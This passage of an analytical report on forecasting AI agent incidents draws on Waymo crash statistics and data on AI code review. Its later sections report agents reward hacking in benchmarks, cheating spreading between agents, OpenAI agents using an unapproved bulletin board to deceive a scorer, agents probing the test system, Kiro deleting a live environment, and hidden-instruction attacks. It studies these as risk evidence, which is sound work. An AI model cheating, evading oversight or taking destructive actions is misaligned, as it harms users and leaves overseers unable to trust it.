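The rate fell in all four cities and by 18 per cent overall, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in four. The rate of crashes with an airbag deployment rose from 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles, which could also be chance, so these figures are weak evidence of any trend.

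Easier roads could account for part of the fall. The human benchmark for San Francisco dropped from 7.91 to 6.71 between September 2025 and June 2026. Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive, so the drop may mean that they moved into safer parts of the Bay Area, although revised human data could have the same effect. Across all cities, the benchmark fell by 5 per cent while Waymo's own rate fell by 9 per cent, so easier roads might explain about half of the improvement. But driving also shifted from Phoenix towards Los Angeles, where Waymo's injury rate is about 50 per cent higher, and this alone would have raised the overall rate by about 5 per cent.

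The effect of software updates is harder to isolate, because Waymo combines all versions in its published rates. Updates may have made the cars safer on any given street while the company sent them to more difficult ones. Testing this would require Waymo to publish crashes and miles for each version on comparable roads.

Changes in reporting can't explain the recent fall in injury crashes, but they make a count of all crashes misleading. Until June 2025, operators had to report any crash with property damage. Now a crash without injuries generally counts only if the damage exceeds $1,000, unless it involved a single vehicle or the driverless car was the striking vehicle. According to Waymo (2025), the new threshold doesn't affect reports of injuries or airbag deployments, but in October 2024 the company began to include injuries of unknown severity. Its previous method had missed eight injury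 crashes in the data up to July 2024. The 2023 figure of 0.6 is therefore probably too low to compare directly with later ones, and the true rate may have fallen somewhat since then.

Comparisons with older data are even less reliable. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), Waymo's test cars had 63 crashes in 4.1 million miles in California between 2015 and 2019, or 15 per million. Unlike today's rate of 0.67 per million, that figure includes crashes without injuries, so the difference of more than 95 per cent is not a reliable measure of improvement. Many crashes are trivial. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo has reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

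Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on what an operator tells a regulator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92 per cent lower and property damage claims 88 per cent lower than for human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re led the study in collaboration with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

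### New cities and motorways

Expansion to new cities has not clearly raised Waymo's crash rate. In Atlanta, the newest city in the data, the injury rate was 0.93 per million miles through March 2026 and 0.81 through June, both above Waymo's average. The June figure is based on seven crashes, so the true rate could be from about 0.3 to 1.7. Including Atlanta raises the overall rate by less than 1 per cent.

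Waymo's record in Austin shows how unreliable early figures can be. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes there was 4 per cent higher than human drivers' between 2021 and 2024, but warned that the sample was small. By June 2026, over 21 million miles, Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was 84 per cent below the human benchmark. The studies count different kinds of crash, but judging the Austin launch by its first results could have been badly misleading.

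Waymo's injury rate can vary much less between cities than the human rate does. The human benchmark is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is only 1.2 times as high. A forecaster who scaled up Waymo's Phoenix rate in line with the human figures would have greatly overestimated its injury rate in San Francisco.

No one yet knows whether motorways raise the rate. Waymo says it has driven too few miles on them for a comparison, so its published rates cover only other roads. Once Waymo includes motorways, the combined rate could fall even if the cars drive no better, because some motorways have far fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

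### Cruise and other operators

Cruise was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco until Cruise left the market after a crash in October 2023. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the two companies there and found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars. The comparison used about a million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, too few to reliably compare their rates of rare, serious crashes.

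Most operators' crashes are public, but their mileage is not. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but could not calculate a rate for either company. Crashes of driverless cars are also hard to identify in the reports because companies record the driver differently. Waymo enters "none" for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "none" in the reports for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and only one from all other companies combined.

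Estimates for the whole industry therefore depend on guesses about mileage. Mengesha and colleagues put autonomous driving in the United States at about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. They got the 2025 figure by scaling up Waymo's mileage using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49 and 68 per cent. The higher estimate is Waymo's share of crash reports. Using it as a share of miles means assuming that every operator crashes equally often, so an incident rate calculated this way is based partly on an assumption about incident rates.

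Cruise's exit also shows how an industry's average crash rate can fall without any car becoming safer. If an operator with a high rate leaves, the average falls even if the other operators' rates don't change. Tracking companies individually, as the Waymo data allow, avoids this problem.

### What is different about software agents

A driverless car does one task. Streets and weather vary, but a mile in Phoenix in 2026 is much like a mile there in 2023. A software agent might answer email one month and manage a company's refunds the next, so its incident rate can change simply because people give it different work.

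Driving also has a natural unit of exposure, which software agents lack. Miles are easy to record, and each one carries some chance of a crash.

Permits slow the growth of driverless fleets. California issues separate permits for driverless pilots and full deployment, and Waymo expanded in steps, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Smaller fleets limit the harm while the crash rate is still uncertain. A company must also show some evidence of safety before it can expand, so a large fleet may have been allowed to grow because its crash rate was already low, rather than becoming safer as it grew. We can't tell from the data how much the permits themselves reduced crashes. Software agents don't need comparable permits, so their use can grow as fast as Codex use did in early 2026.

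Regulators also know whom to stop when a driverless car causes harm. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended all its autonomous driving. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfake software, which anonymous users had copied thousands of times before any authority could intervene. Agents run on a company's own servers are closer to driverless cars in this respect, because the company can switch them off, while agents built on models that anyone can download are closer to deepfake software.

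Researchers can use decades of police reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers, although the data need correcting. There is no similar record of how often human assistants book the wrong hotel or programmers delete a live database. Without one, a developer could show that its agent was improving but not that it was safer than the person it replaced.

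## Does wider use make each agent task more or less risky?

Wider use of AI agents has some effects that raise the risk of each task and others that lower it, and there is too little public data to tell which are larger. Longer tasks, less human checking, more attackers and interaction between agents tend to raise the risk. Developers lower it when they fix the faults that users run into. The average risk per task also depends on which models people choose, so it can rise even while every model improves, if people shift to riskier ones.

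In the best-documented case, a software company used AI to double its output of code changes, and the share that developers later undid did not rise. But people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, so some problems may have gone unnoticed.

### Longer tasks

The longer a task is, the more chances an agent has to go wrong. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford modelled this with a constant hazard rate. For every minute that a person would need for the task, the agent runs the same small risk of failing. If h is the hazard rate and t is the length of the task, then:

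**chance of success = e^(−ht)**

An agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, it would have to stick to tasks that take a person less than a minute.

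Ord fitted the model to METR's tests of agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. The best agent in those tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of about an hour, and the half-life of leading agents had been doubling every seven months. Those figures date from early 2025 and are now history, but the formula can still show how longer tasks affect risk. In this invented example, the agent improves while its tasks get longer:

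| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of failure per hour of work | 10% | 5% |
| Length of each task | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Chance of failure per task | 10% | 18.5% |
| Failed tasks in 1 million hours of work | 100,000 | 46,000 |

The agent becomes half as likely to fail in any given hour, but each task is nearly twice as likely to fail because it now takes four hours. The number of failed tasks still falls by more than half, since a million hours of work now contains only 250,000 tasks. A forecaster who multiplied the new failure rate per task by the old number of tasks would overestimate the total.

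If people lengthen their tasks as fast as the agent's half-life grows, the failure rate per task stays the same. For example, if users always delegate tasks a tenth as long as the half-life, about 7 per cent of those tasks fail, whether the half-life is an hour or a month. Users who respond to a better agent by giving it harder work would be behaving much like drivers under risk compensation.

In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another analysis of METR's data allowed the hazard to change during a task. For every model, the hazard seemed to fall as the task went on. Very long tasks would then be less risky than the half-life implies, and very short tasks would be riskier. But two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ twentyfold for the length of task an agent can complete with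 99 per cent reliability.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that mixing easy and hard tasks could make the hazard appear to fall when it doesn't fall for any task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10 per cent chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50 per cent chance. In the first hour, 30 per cent of all tasks fail. The remaining tasks are mostly easy, so only 24 per cent of them fail in the second hour, although no task has become safer. Zhao proves that success rates at different task lengths, however precisely METR measures them, can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

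Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of 24 calculations and then extended the chain to 48. The model got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter chain, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, fell further, with its success on the first 48 steps dropping by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew to 96. Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are small models doing arithmetic, but the result suggests that a longer task can be riskier than Ord's formula implies, because even its early steps become harder.

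Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on a task in which each step revealed where to look next. Seven completed every two-step task, but none completed more than a third of the 16-step tasks. Mittal also concludes that the hazard rises during a run, because accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third. This evidence is weak because the models rarely recovered from a first mistake, so their later steps would have been less accurate even if the risk of a first mistake had stayed constant.

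### Failure and harm

None of these tests measures harm. An agent fails one of METR's tasks if it doesn't finish it correctly, and often this only wastes time. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified reports from users whose agents misbehaved. A language model classified 41 per cent as causing no real damage, 38 per cent as causing a loss the user could recover, 17 per cent as hard to put right, and 3 per cent as irreversible or critical. People are more likely to post about serious failures than minor ones, so the true share of harmless failures is probably higher.

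An agent can also do harm while succeeding at its task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up storage space and did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

The incident rate can therefore rise even when the failure rate falls. If an agent fails half as often but each failure is three times as likely to do harm, incidents per task rise by 50 per cent. Failures could be more likely to do harm on longer tasks if those tasks require wider permissions. An agent that runs a week-long project probably needs access to more accounts and files than one that answers a single email.

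### Fewer human checks

A person who checks an agent's work can catch a mistake before it does harm. The incident rate then depends on the checker as well as the agent:

**incident rate = rate of harmful errors × share of errors that nobody catches**

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 10 per cent of tasks and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors, so 2 per cent of tasks end in harm. A better version makes errors in 5 per cent of tasks, but reviewers trust it more and catch only 40 per cent of them, so the incident rate rises to 3 per cent.

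Software companies keep some of the best records of human checking, because their systems log who reviewed each code change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

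Human review did not keep pace with the number of changes, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers made up for much of this decline, as their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. If the 89 per cent figure also holds for early 2025, the number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold.

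At this company, the decline also affected code that AI had not written. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a modest difference between AI-assisted and other changes at 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes typically differed by 8.1 percentage points.

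Reviewers in those organisations also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent for changes with no sign of AI. The drop in the second group makes it more likely that reviewers were short of time, although some of that code may contain AI work that the study failed to detect. Cleaner code could also explain part of the drop.

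Code review is only a rough guide to other kinds of supervision. A reviewer looks at a change before it takes effect, but someone who lets an agent shop or send email may have to interrupt it mid-task, and may not notice a mistake until the agent has already paid or sent the message.

The entrepreneur Boris Tane has proposed letting agents respond first to outages and call a person only when they get stuck. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* discusses this proposal, and the blog's author fears that an agent won't recognise when it is stuck and will make the outage worse. People would then have to sort out the original fault and the agent's failed repairs together. No data supports this prediction, but agents could plausibly make outages rarer and the remaining ones harder to fix in this way.

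### Twice the code, the same share undone

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat or fell slightly despite fewer human checks. They estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4-fold and all changes per developer 1.8-fold. This implies 22 per cent fewer reverts per change, and an elasticity of reverts with respect to changes of about 0.57.

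The improvement looks larger per line of code because the typical change also became longer. Lines changed per developer grew about 2.2-fold, so reverts per line fell by nearly 40 per cent.

However, reverts are a weak measure of incidents. Developers revert a change only after someone finds a fault in it, and with fewer people reading the code, faults may take longer to surface. Bug fixes also grew 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall, but He and colleagues had no records of the bugs, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

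He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had no limits on AI spending and many new projects, where AI helped most. A firm with older code and less money might have seen different results.

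### Outages at Amazon

Amazon's experience was more troubling. In early 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company's retail business had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages (quoted in Orosz, 2026, *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*). An internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers. The note listed AI-assisted code changes among several factors.

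In a separate incident in December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud computing business let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a tool that customers use to calculate costs. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the tool's whole environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours.

These cases show that coding agents can contribute to serious outages, but we can't tell from them whether the incident rate rose. To find out, we'd need the number of outages and code changes before and after Amazon's engineers adopted AI.

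Amazon's outages are compatible with the flat revert share at the other company. A faulty change that took down a service for 13 hours would count as one revert in He and colleagues' data, the same as a change that misspelled a button's label.

Orosz argues, reasonably, that the engineers are to blame for such outages because they gave an agent overly broad permissions. A forecaster still has to count the outages, whoever was at fault. If wider use brings in people who are less careful with permissions, incidents per task will rise even if the agents stay the same.

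### The mix of models

The average risk of a task also depends on which models people use. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests from an AI security company, includes a test of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task instead of doing it properly. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and published the share of runs in which each one cheated. The table shows eight of them, with some of the figures from Faisal's report on the launch in December 2026:

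| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Small differences between rates mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it has a commercial interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates count runs with cheating, which may harm nobody, so they are not incident rates.

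With differences this large, a shift in which models people use can outweigh the progress of every model. Suppose people use two models, one careful and one careless. Both improve over a year, but the careless one gains users:

| | Cheating rate, year 1 | Share of tasks, year 1 | Cheating rate, year 2 | Share of tasks, year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful model | 4% | 90% | 2% | 70% |
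| Careless model | 50% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| **All tasks** | **8.6%** | **100%** | **13.4%** | **100%** |

The average rate rises by more than half, although both models cheat less than before. If the shares had stayed the same, the average would have fallen to 5.8 per cent.

Wider use could cause such a shift if new users prefer models that are cheap or free to download. The four models with downloadable weights in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs, far more often than the best closed models. But the average cheating rate falls as customers switch from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated less than a third as often.

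The instructions people give their agents also affect risk. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0 per cent with ordinary instructions and 8.5 per cent when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. However, stricter instructions increased cheating in four of the models. A user experienced at instructing agents might therefore see much less cheating than a beginner using the same model.

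### Attackers

Wider use gives criminals more reason to attack agents. A web page with hidden instructions for agents is hardly worth creating if few agents will read it, but it could be profitable once millions of them carry their owners' payment details. If each agent reads the same number of pages as before, and the share of pages with hidden instructions grows in proportion to the number of agents, the total number of encounters grows with the square of the number of agents, an elasticity of 2.

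The share of attacks that succeed depends on the model. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make models break their safety rules. It counts 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 per cent. In its November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent against the most resistant model to 11.4 per cent against the least resistant.

Even the most resistant model is vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs about 25 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success against the least resistant model, and about 1,000 against the most resistant. Software can make 1,000 attempts with little effort, unless the developer notices and blocks the attacker.

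Gray Swan reported similar results in March 2026 from a contest in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 hidden-instruction attacks on 13 models. Every model failed at least once. Such contests measure how well attacks work when people try hard, but not how often criminals try. If developers halve the success rate while attempts per task quadruple, successful attacks per task still double.

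A model that rarely cheats may still be vulnerable to attackers. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions, but cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The mix of models that causes the fewest accidents may therefore differ from the mix that best resists attacks.

### Agents that meet other agents

As more people use agents, the agents will interact with one another more often. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500. If every pair were equally likely to have a harmful encounter, incidents would grow roughly with the square of the number of agents, as two-car crashes do when traffic grows on the same roads.

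In practice no agent deals with all the others. If each agent has 20 contacts no matter how many agents exist, n agents form only 10n pairs, and the risk per agent stays constant. The incident rate therefore depends on whether the number of contacts per agent grows.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how contact between agents changes their behaviour. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was still empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of them cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

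Catching cheats gave only limited protection, since 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The behaviour also carried over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had earlier seen an empty record.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If each exposure had that effect, cheating would keep spreading as long as each cheating agent's work reached at least three agents that hadn't yet seen any cheating. The percentages probably wouldn't apply to an agent that buys shoes from a shop's agent, since neither has much reason to copy the other. Teams of coding agents that build on each other's work are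 more similar to these networks.

Agents have also communicated with each other when their developer meant to isolate them, as about 1,200 OpenAI agents did in the July 2026 test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Faisal, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Updates that reach everyone at once

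A developer can change every copy of an agent in a day, whereas a safer car takes years to replace the old ones on the road. A bad update spreads just as quickly as a good one. Orosz describes a fault on Claude's website that erased the first words people typed whenever they opened the page. It affected every paying customer on every visit, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed until Orosz complained publicly. The fault was gone three days after the complaint.

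Yearly averages can hide a dangerous update. Suppose an update makes an agent ten times as likely to cause an incident, and the developer withdraws it after three days. If people use the agent equally every day, the average incident rate for the year rises by only 7 per cent. But the number of people hurt in those three days grows in proportion to use, and their losses occur close together because they all run the same model.

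More users also help a developer find faults sooner. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks appears about every ten days if people run 10,000 tasks a day. At 10 million tasks a day, it appears about 100 times on the first day. The developer then has a much better chance of spotting the pattern, but if the repair takes three days, about 300 incidents will have happened by then.

### How developers respond

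The clearest way wider use can make each task safer is by revealing faults, which developers then repair. Suppose an agent has 1,000 hidden faults, each of which causes a failure once in a million tasks on average, and the developer repairs each fault after it first appears. At first, one task in 1,000 fails. After a million tasks, about 37 per cent of the faults remain, and the failure rate is one in 2,700. After three million tasks, 5 per cent remain, and the rate is one in 20,000.

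In this example the improvement comes from use itself, so doubling the number of tasks per day would halve the time the improvement takes. But the example assumes that the developer notices every fault, that every repair works and that updates introduce no new faults. In Kouremetis's tests, one repair worked only partly. When the instructions forbade agents to search the web for answers, some of the cheating shifted to probing the system that ran the test.

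Developers can sometimes reduce a risk very quickly, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2025 with ChatGPT's responses to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. It could do this by changing one model, without persuading millions of users to behave differently.

Amazon responded to its outages by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The rule restores a human check where mistakes seem most likely, but it adds work for people who may already be overstretched, as reviewers were at the company that He and colleagues studied. If junior engineers double their output again, senior engineers will have to spend twice as long on approvals or review each change less carefully.

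## Could a few large losses outweigh many small ones?

A few large losses could outweigh all the small ones, even if agents cause fewer incidents per use. Losses from cyberattacks and software failures seem to follow this pattern. Three developers supply most of the AI models that businesses use, so a single fault could hit many users at once. It isn't yet clear whether the average AI incident is becoming more costly, because the evidence is mostly a few lawsuits, and wider use makes a record loss more likely even if incidents don't become more dangerous.

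### Safer tasks, six times the loss

Suppose the incident rate falls by 80 per cent, roughly as the index of AI incidents and use did between 2023 and 2025. If use grows tenfold and the average loss triples, the total loss is 0.2 × 10 × 3 = 6 times as large:

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 10 million | 100 million | 10-fold |
| Incidents per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 0.2 | −80% |
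| Incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2-fold |
| Average loss per incident | $200 | $600 | 3-fold |
| Total loss | $200,000 | $1.2 million | 6-fold |
| Loss per task | 2 cents | 1.2 cents | −40% |

Each task is safer, whether we count incidents or dollars. But an insurer that covered every task would pay out six times as much.

The average loss can triple even if almost every incident costs the same as before. If 1,998 of the 2,000 incidents still cost $200, two losses of about $400,000 each would raise the average to about $600. The median would stay at $200, so a forecaster who tracked only the median would miss the increase.

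### Heavy tails

A loss distribution is heavy-tailed if very large losses are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since one billionaire in a stadium may own more than everyone else there put together. The tallest person in the stadium adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height, so height is not heavy-tailed.

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is a power law:

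**chance that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^a**

Here m is the smallest loss and a is the tail exponent. The lower a is, the more common huge losses are. If a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the average loss tends to keep rising as more losses are recorded.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) estimated this exponent from cyber insurance claims for 2020 to 2024. It used a language model to find more than 150 events that hit at least two organisations, and measured each event's size by its number of victims. It estimated a at 0.74, so an event ten times as large is only about 5.5 times as rare.

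If 1,000 AI losses of at least $1,000 each followed the same curve, we would expect:

| Size of loss | Expected number | Expected combined loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 818 | $2.3 million |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 149 | $4.2 million |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 27 | $7.7 million |
| $1 million to $10 million | 4.9 | $14 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.9 | $26 million |
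| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.16 | $47 million |

The rarest losses in the table cost the most in total. If 1,000 losses distributed as in the table occur each year, about four years in five have no loss above $100 million, and the average loss in those years is around $54,000. A single $500 million loss would raise that year's average roughly tenfold. A forecaster with data only from years without such a loss could not tell from the average that one was possible.

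The exponent is uncertain. Henderson and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution, in which extreme losses are rarer, fitted the data about as well. They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit attack, the largest in their data, would happen once every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years.

Losses in automated finance are also concentrated. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) studied cryptocurrency thefts and system failures that an emergency intervention could have limited, and found that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80 per cent of the losses. The paper also says that a statistical test confirmed that the losses follow a power law. But the reported p-value, below 0.001, would normally count against a power law, so the evidence for concentration is stronger than the evidence for that particular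 distribution.

For language models, the closest evidence concerns errors rather than financial losses. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rated the severity of errors by 21 models. In 17 of them, the frequency of errors fell more slowly at high severity than an exponential curve would predict. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model. The severity scale had only eight levels above zero, so the study can't be used to estimate how common a catastrophe would be.

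### Are the largest losses growing?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the worst AI incidents are becoming more costly. Its early example is Air Canada's chatbot, which in 2022 invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour. By 2025, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over an AI search feature's false statements, which allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also filed wrongful-death suits against AI developers, and according to the paper, each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

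These cases are weak evidence of a trend. They are a few examples picked from many, and some of the amounts are claims or guesses about future settlements. They also involve chatbots and a search feature, not agents that took actions.

The largest of many losses tends to be bigger than the largest of a few, so even a complete list of lawsuits could mislead. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140 per cent from 2024. If claim sizes have a tail exponent of 0.74, that increase alone would make the largest claim about 3.3 times as large (2.4^(1/0.74)). With an exponent of 2, which means a much lighter tail, it would still be about 1.5 times as large.

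A better test than the largest loss on record is whether the share of incidents above a fixed loss, such as $10 million, is growing. More incidents would raise the record without changing that share. No public source seems to include enough dollar figures to run this test.

Severity ratings can partly substitute for data on the size of losses. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the number of incidents with moderate or severe harm of several kinds almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. That count could have risen simply because the database grew. A language model assigned the ratings, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges that nobody has systematically validated them. Malicious users also account for a growing share of these incidents, so part of the increase may reflect misuse rather than worse mistakes by AI systems.

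### One fault, many users

Failures are correlated if one cause makes many of them happen together. Suppose a million people each have a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $1,000 to an agent. If the failures are independent, about 10,000 people lose money each year, and their total loss is almost always between $9.7 million and $10.3 million.

Now suppose all the failures come from one shared fault, which has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year and hits everyone. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the total is zero in most years and $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs. After ten years, there is a 90 per cent chance that the record contains no losses.

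*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models this risk for firms that rely on the same software service. An agent that misbehaves may disrupt the service, and then every firm can lose income. If X is the total amount of misbehaviour and ξ is the rate at which each unit of it disrupts the service, then:

**chance of a common loss = 1 − e^(−ξX)**

If ξX is 0.02, the chance is about 2 per cent, and doubling the misbehaviour raises it to 3.9 per cent. If twice as many firms also depend on the service, the expected loss nearly quadruples, which is an elasticity of almost 2. The paper assumes this relationship rather than measuring it, but it is a plausible way for losses to grow faster than use.

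AI agents share many such points of failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that three model developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) support over 80 per cent of deployments. The estimate comes from a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), which puts their shares of business use at 40, 27 and 21 per cent. These shares approximate spending on direct access to models, not the number of agents in use. The survey covered about 500 American decision-makers, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

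Many businesses use more than one developer. The investment firm a16z cites figures for 1,000 companies showing that around 85 per cent use OpenAI and 55 per cent use Anthropic, so at least 40 per cent must use both. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another developer, and each developer also runs several models that fail in different ways.

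A backup helps most when a model stops working. It helps much less when the model keeps running but makes plausible mistakes, because nobody knows to switch. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its ChatGPT models so flattering that it reinforced some users' delusions, and withdrew it a week later. A backup from a different developer may also run on the same cloud, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60 per cent of cloud computing.

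Researchers found most of the known flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them at scale. One could have exposed customer data through every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues that because there have been so few disasters, insurers have to estimate the risk from similar events, such as cloud outages and faulty software updates.

### The CrowdStrike outage

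The best-measured event of this kind is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty software update that brought down 8.5 million systems, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. The outage grounded planes and disrupted hospitals and banks.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage among America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them, at an average cost of $44 million. Airlines lost an average of $143 million each, while the manufacturers affected lost only $6 million each. Health care and banking bore 57 per cent of the losses but had only 20 per cent of the group's revenue.

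Even this shared fault did not harm every exposed company. Fortune (2024) reports that nearly 60 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, or almost 300, were CrowdStrike customers, so well over half of those customers had no significant losses. A forecast that assumed every customer of a failed AI model would lose money could predict more than twice as many losses as actually occur.

Estimates of the total loss differ by a factor of ten or more, even for an outage this famous. *Rewriting History*, by Henderson and colleagues, uses $1.7 billion, from a dataset of cyber catastrophes by Johansmeyer (2026). That is less than a third of the $5.4 billion Parametrix estimates for large American companies alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts American losses at "some tens of billions", but one of the two articles it cites for this reports Parametrix's figure.

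A faulty AI model might do more or less damage than the CrowdStrike update. Parametrix found that companies relying on physical computers took longer to recover, whereas an AI developer can restore an earlier model on its own servers. But restoring the model doesn't reverse payments an agent has already made or bring back files it has deleted. An agent's mistakes may also take longer to notice than CrowdStrike's fault, which was obvious within minutes.

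### Why road deaths are more predictable

Road deaths are almost the opposite. A crash usually kills one or a few people, and one crash rarely causes another elsewhere. If the roughly 36,600 American road deaths in 2025 had been independent, chance alone would typically have moved the total by about 190, or 0.5 per cent. Even a crash that killed 50 people would have added 0.14 per cent to the total.

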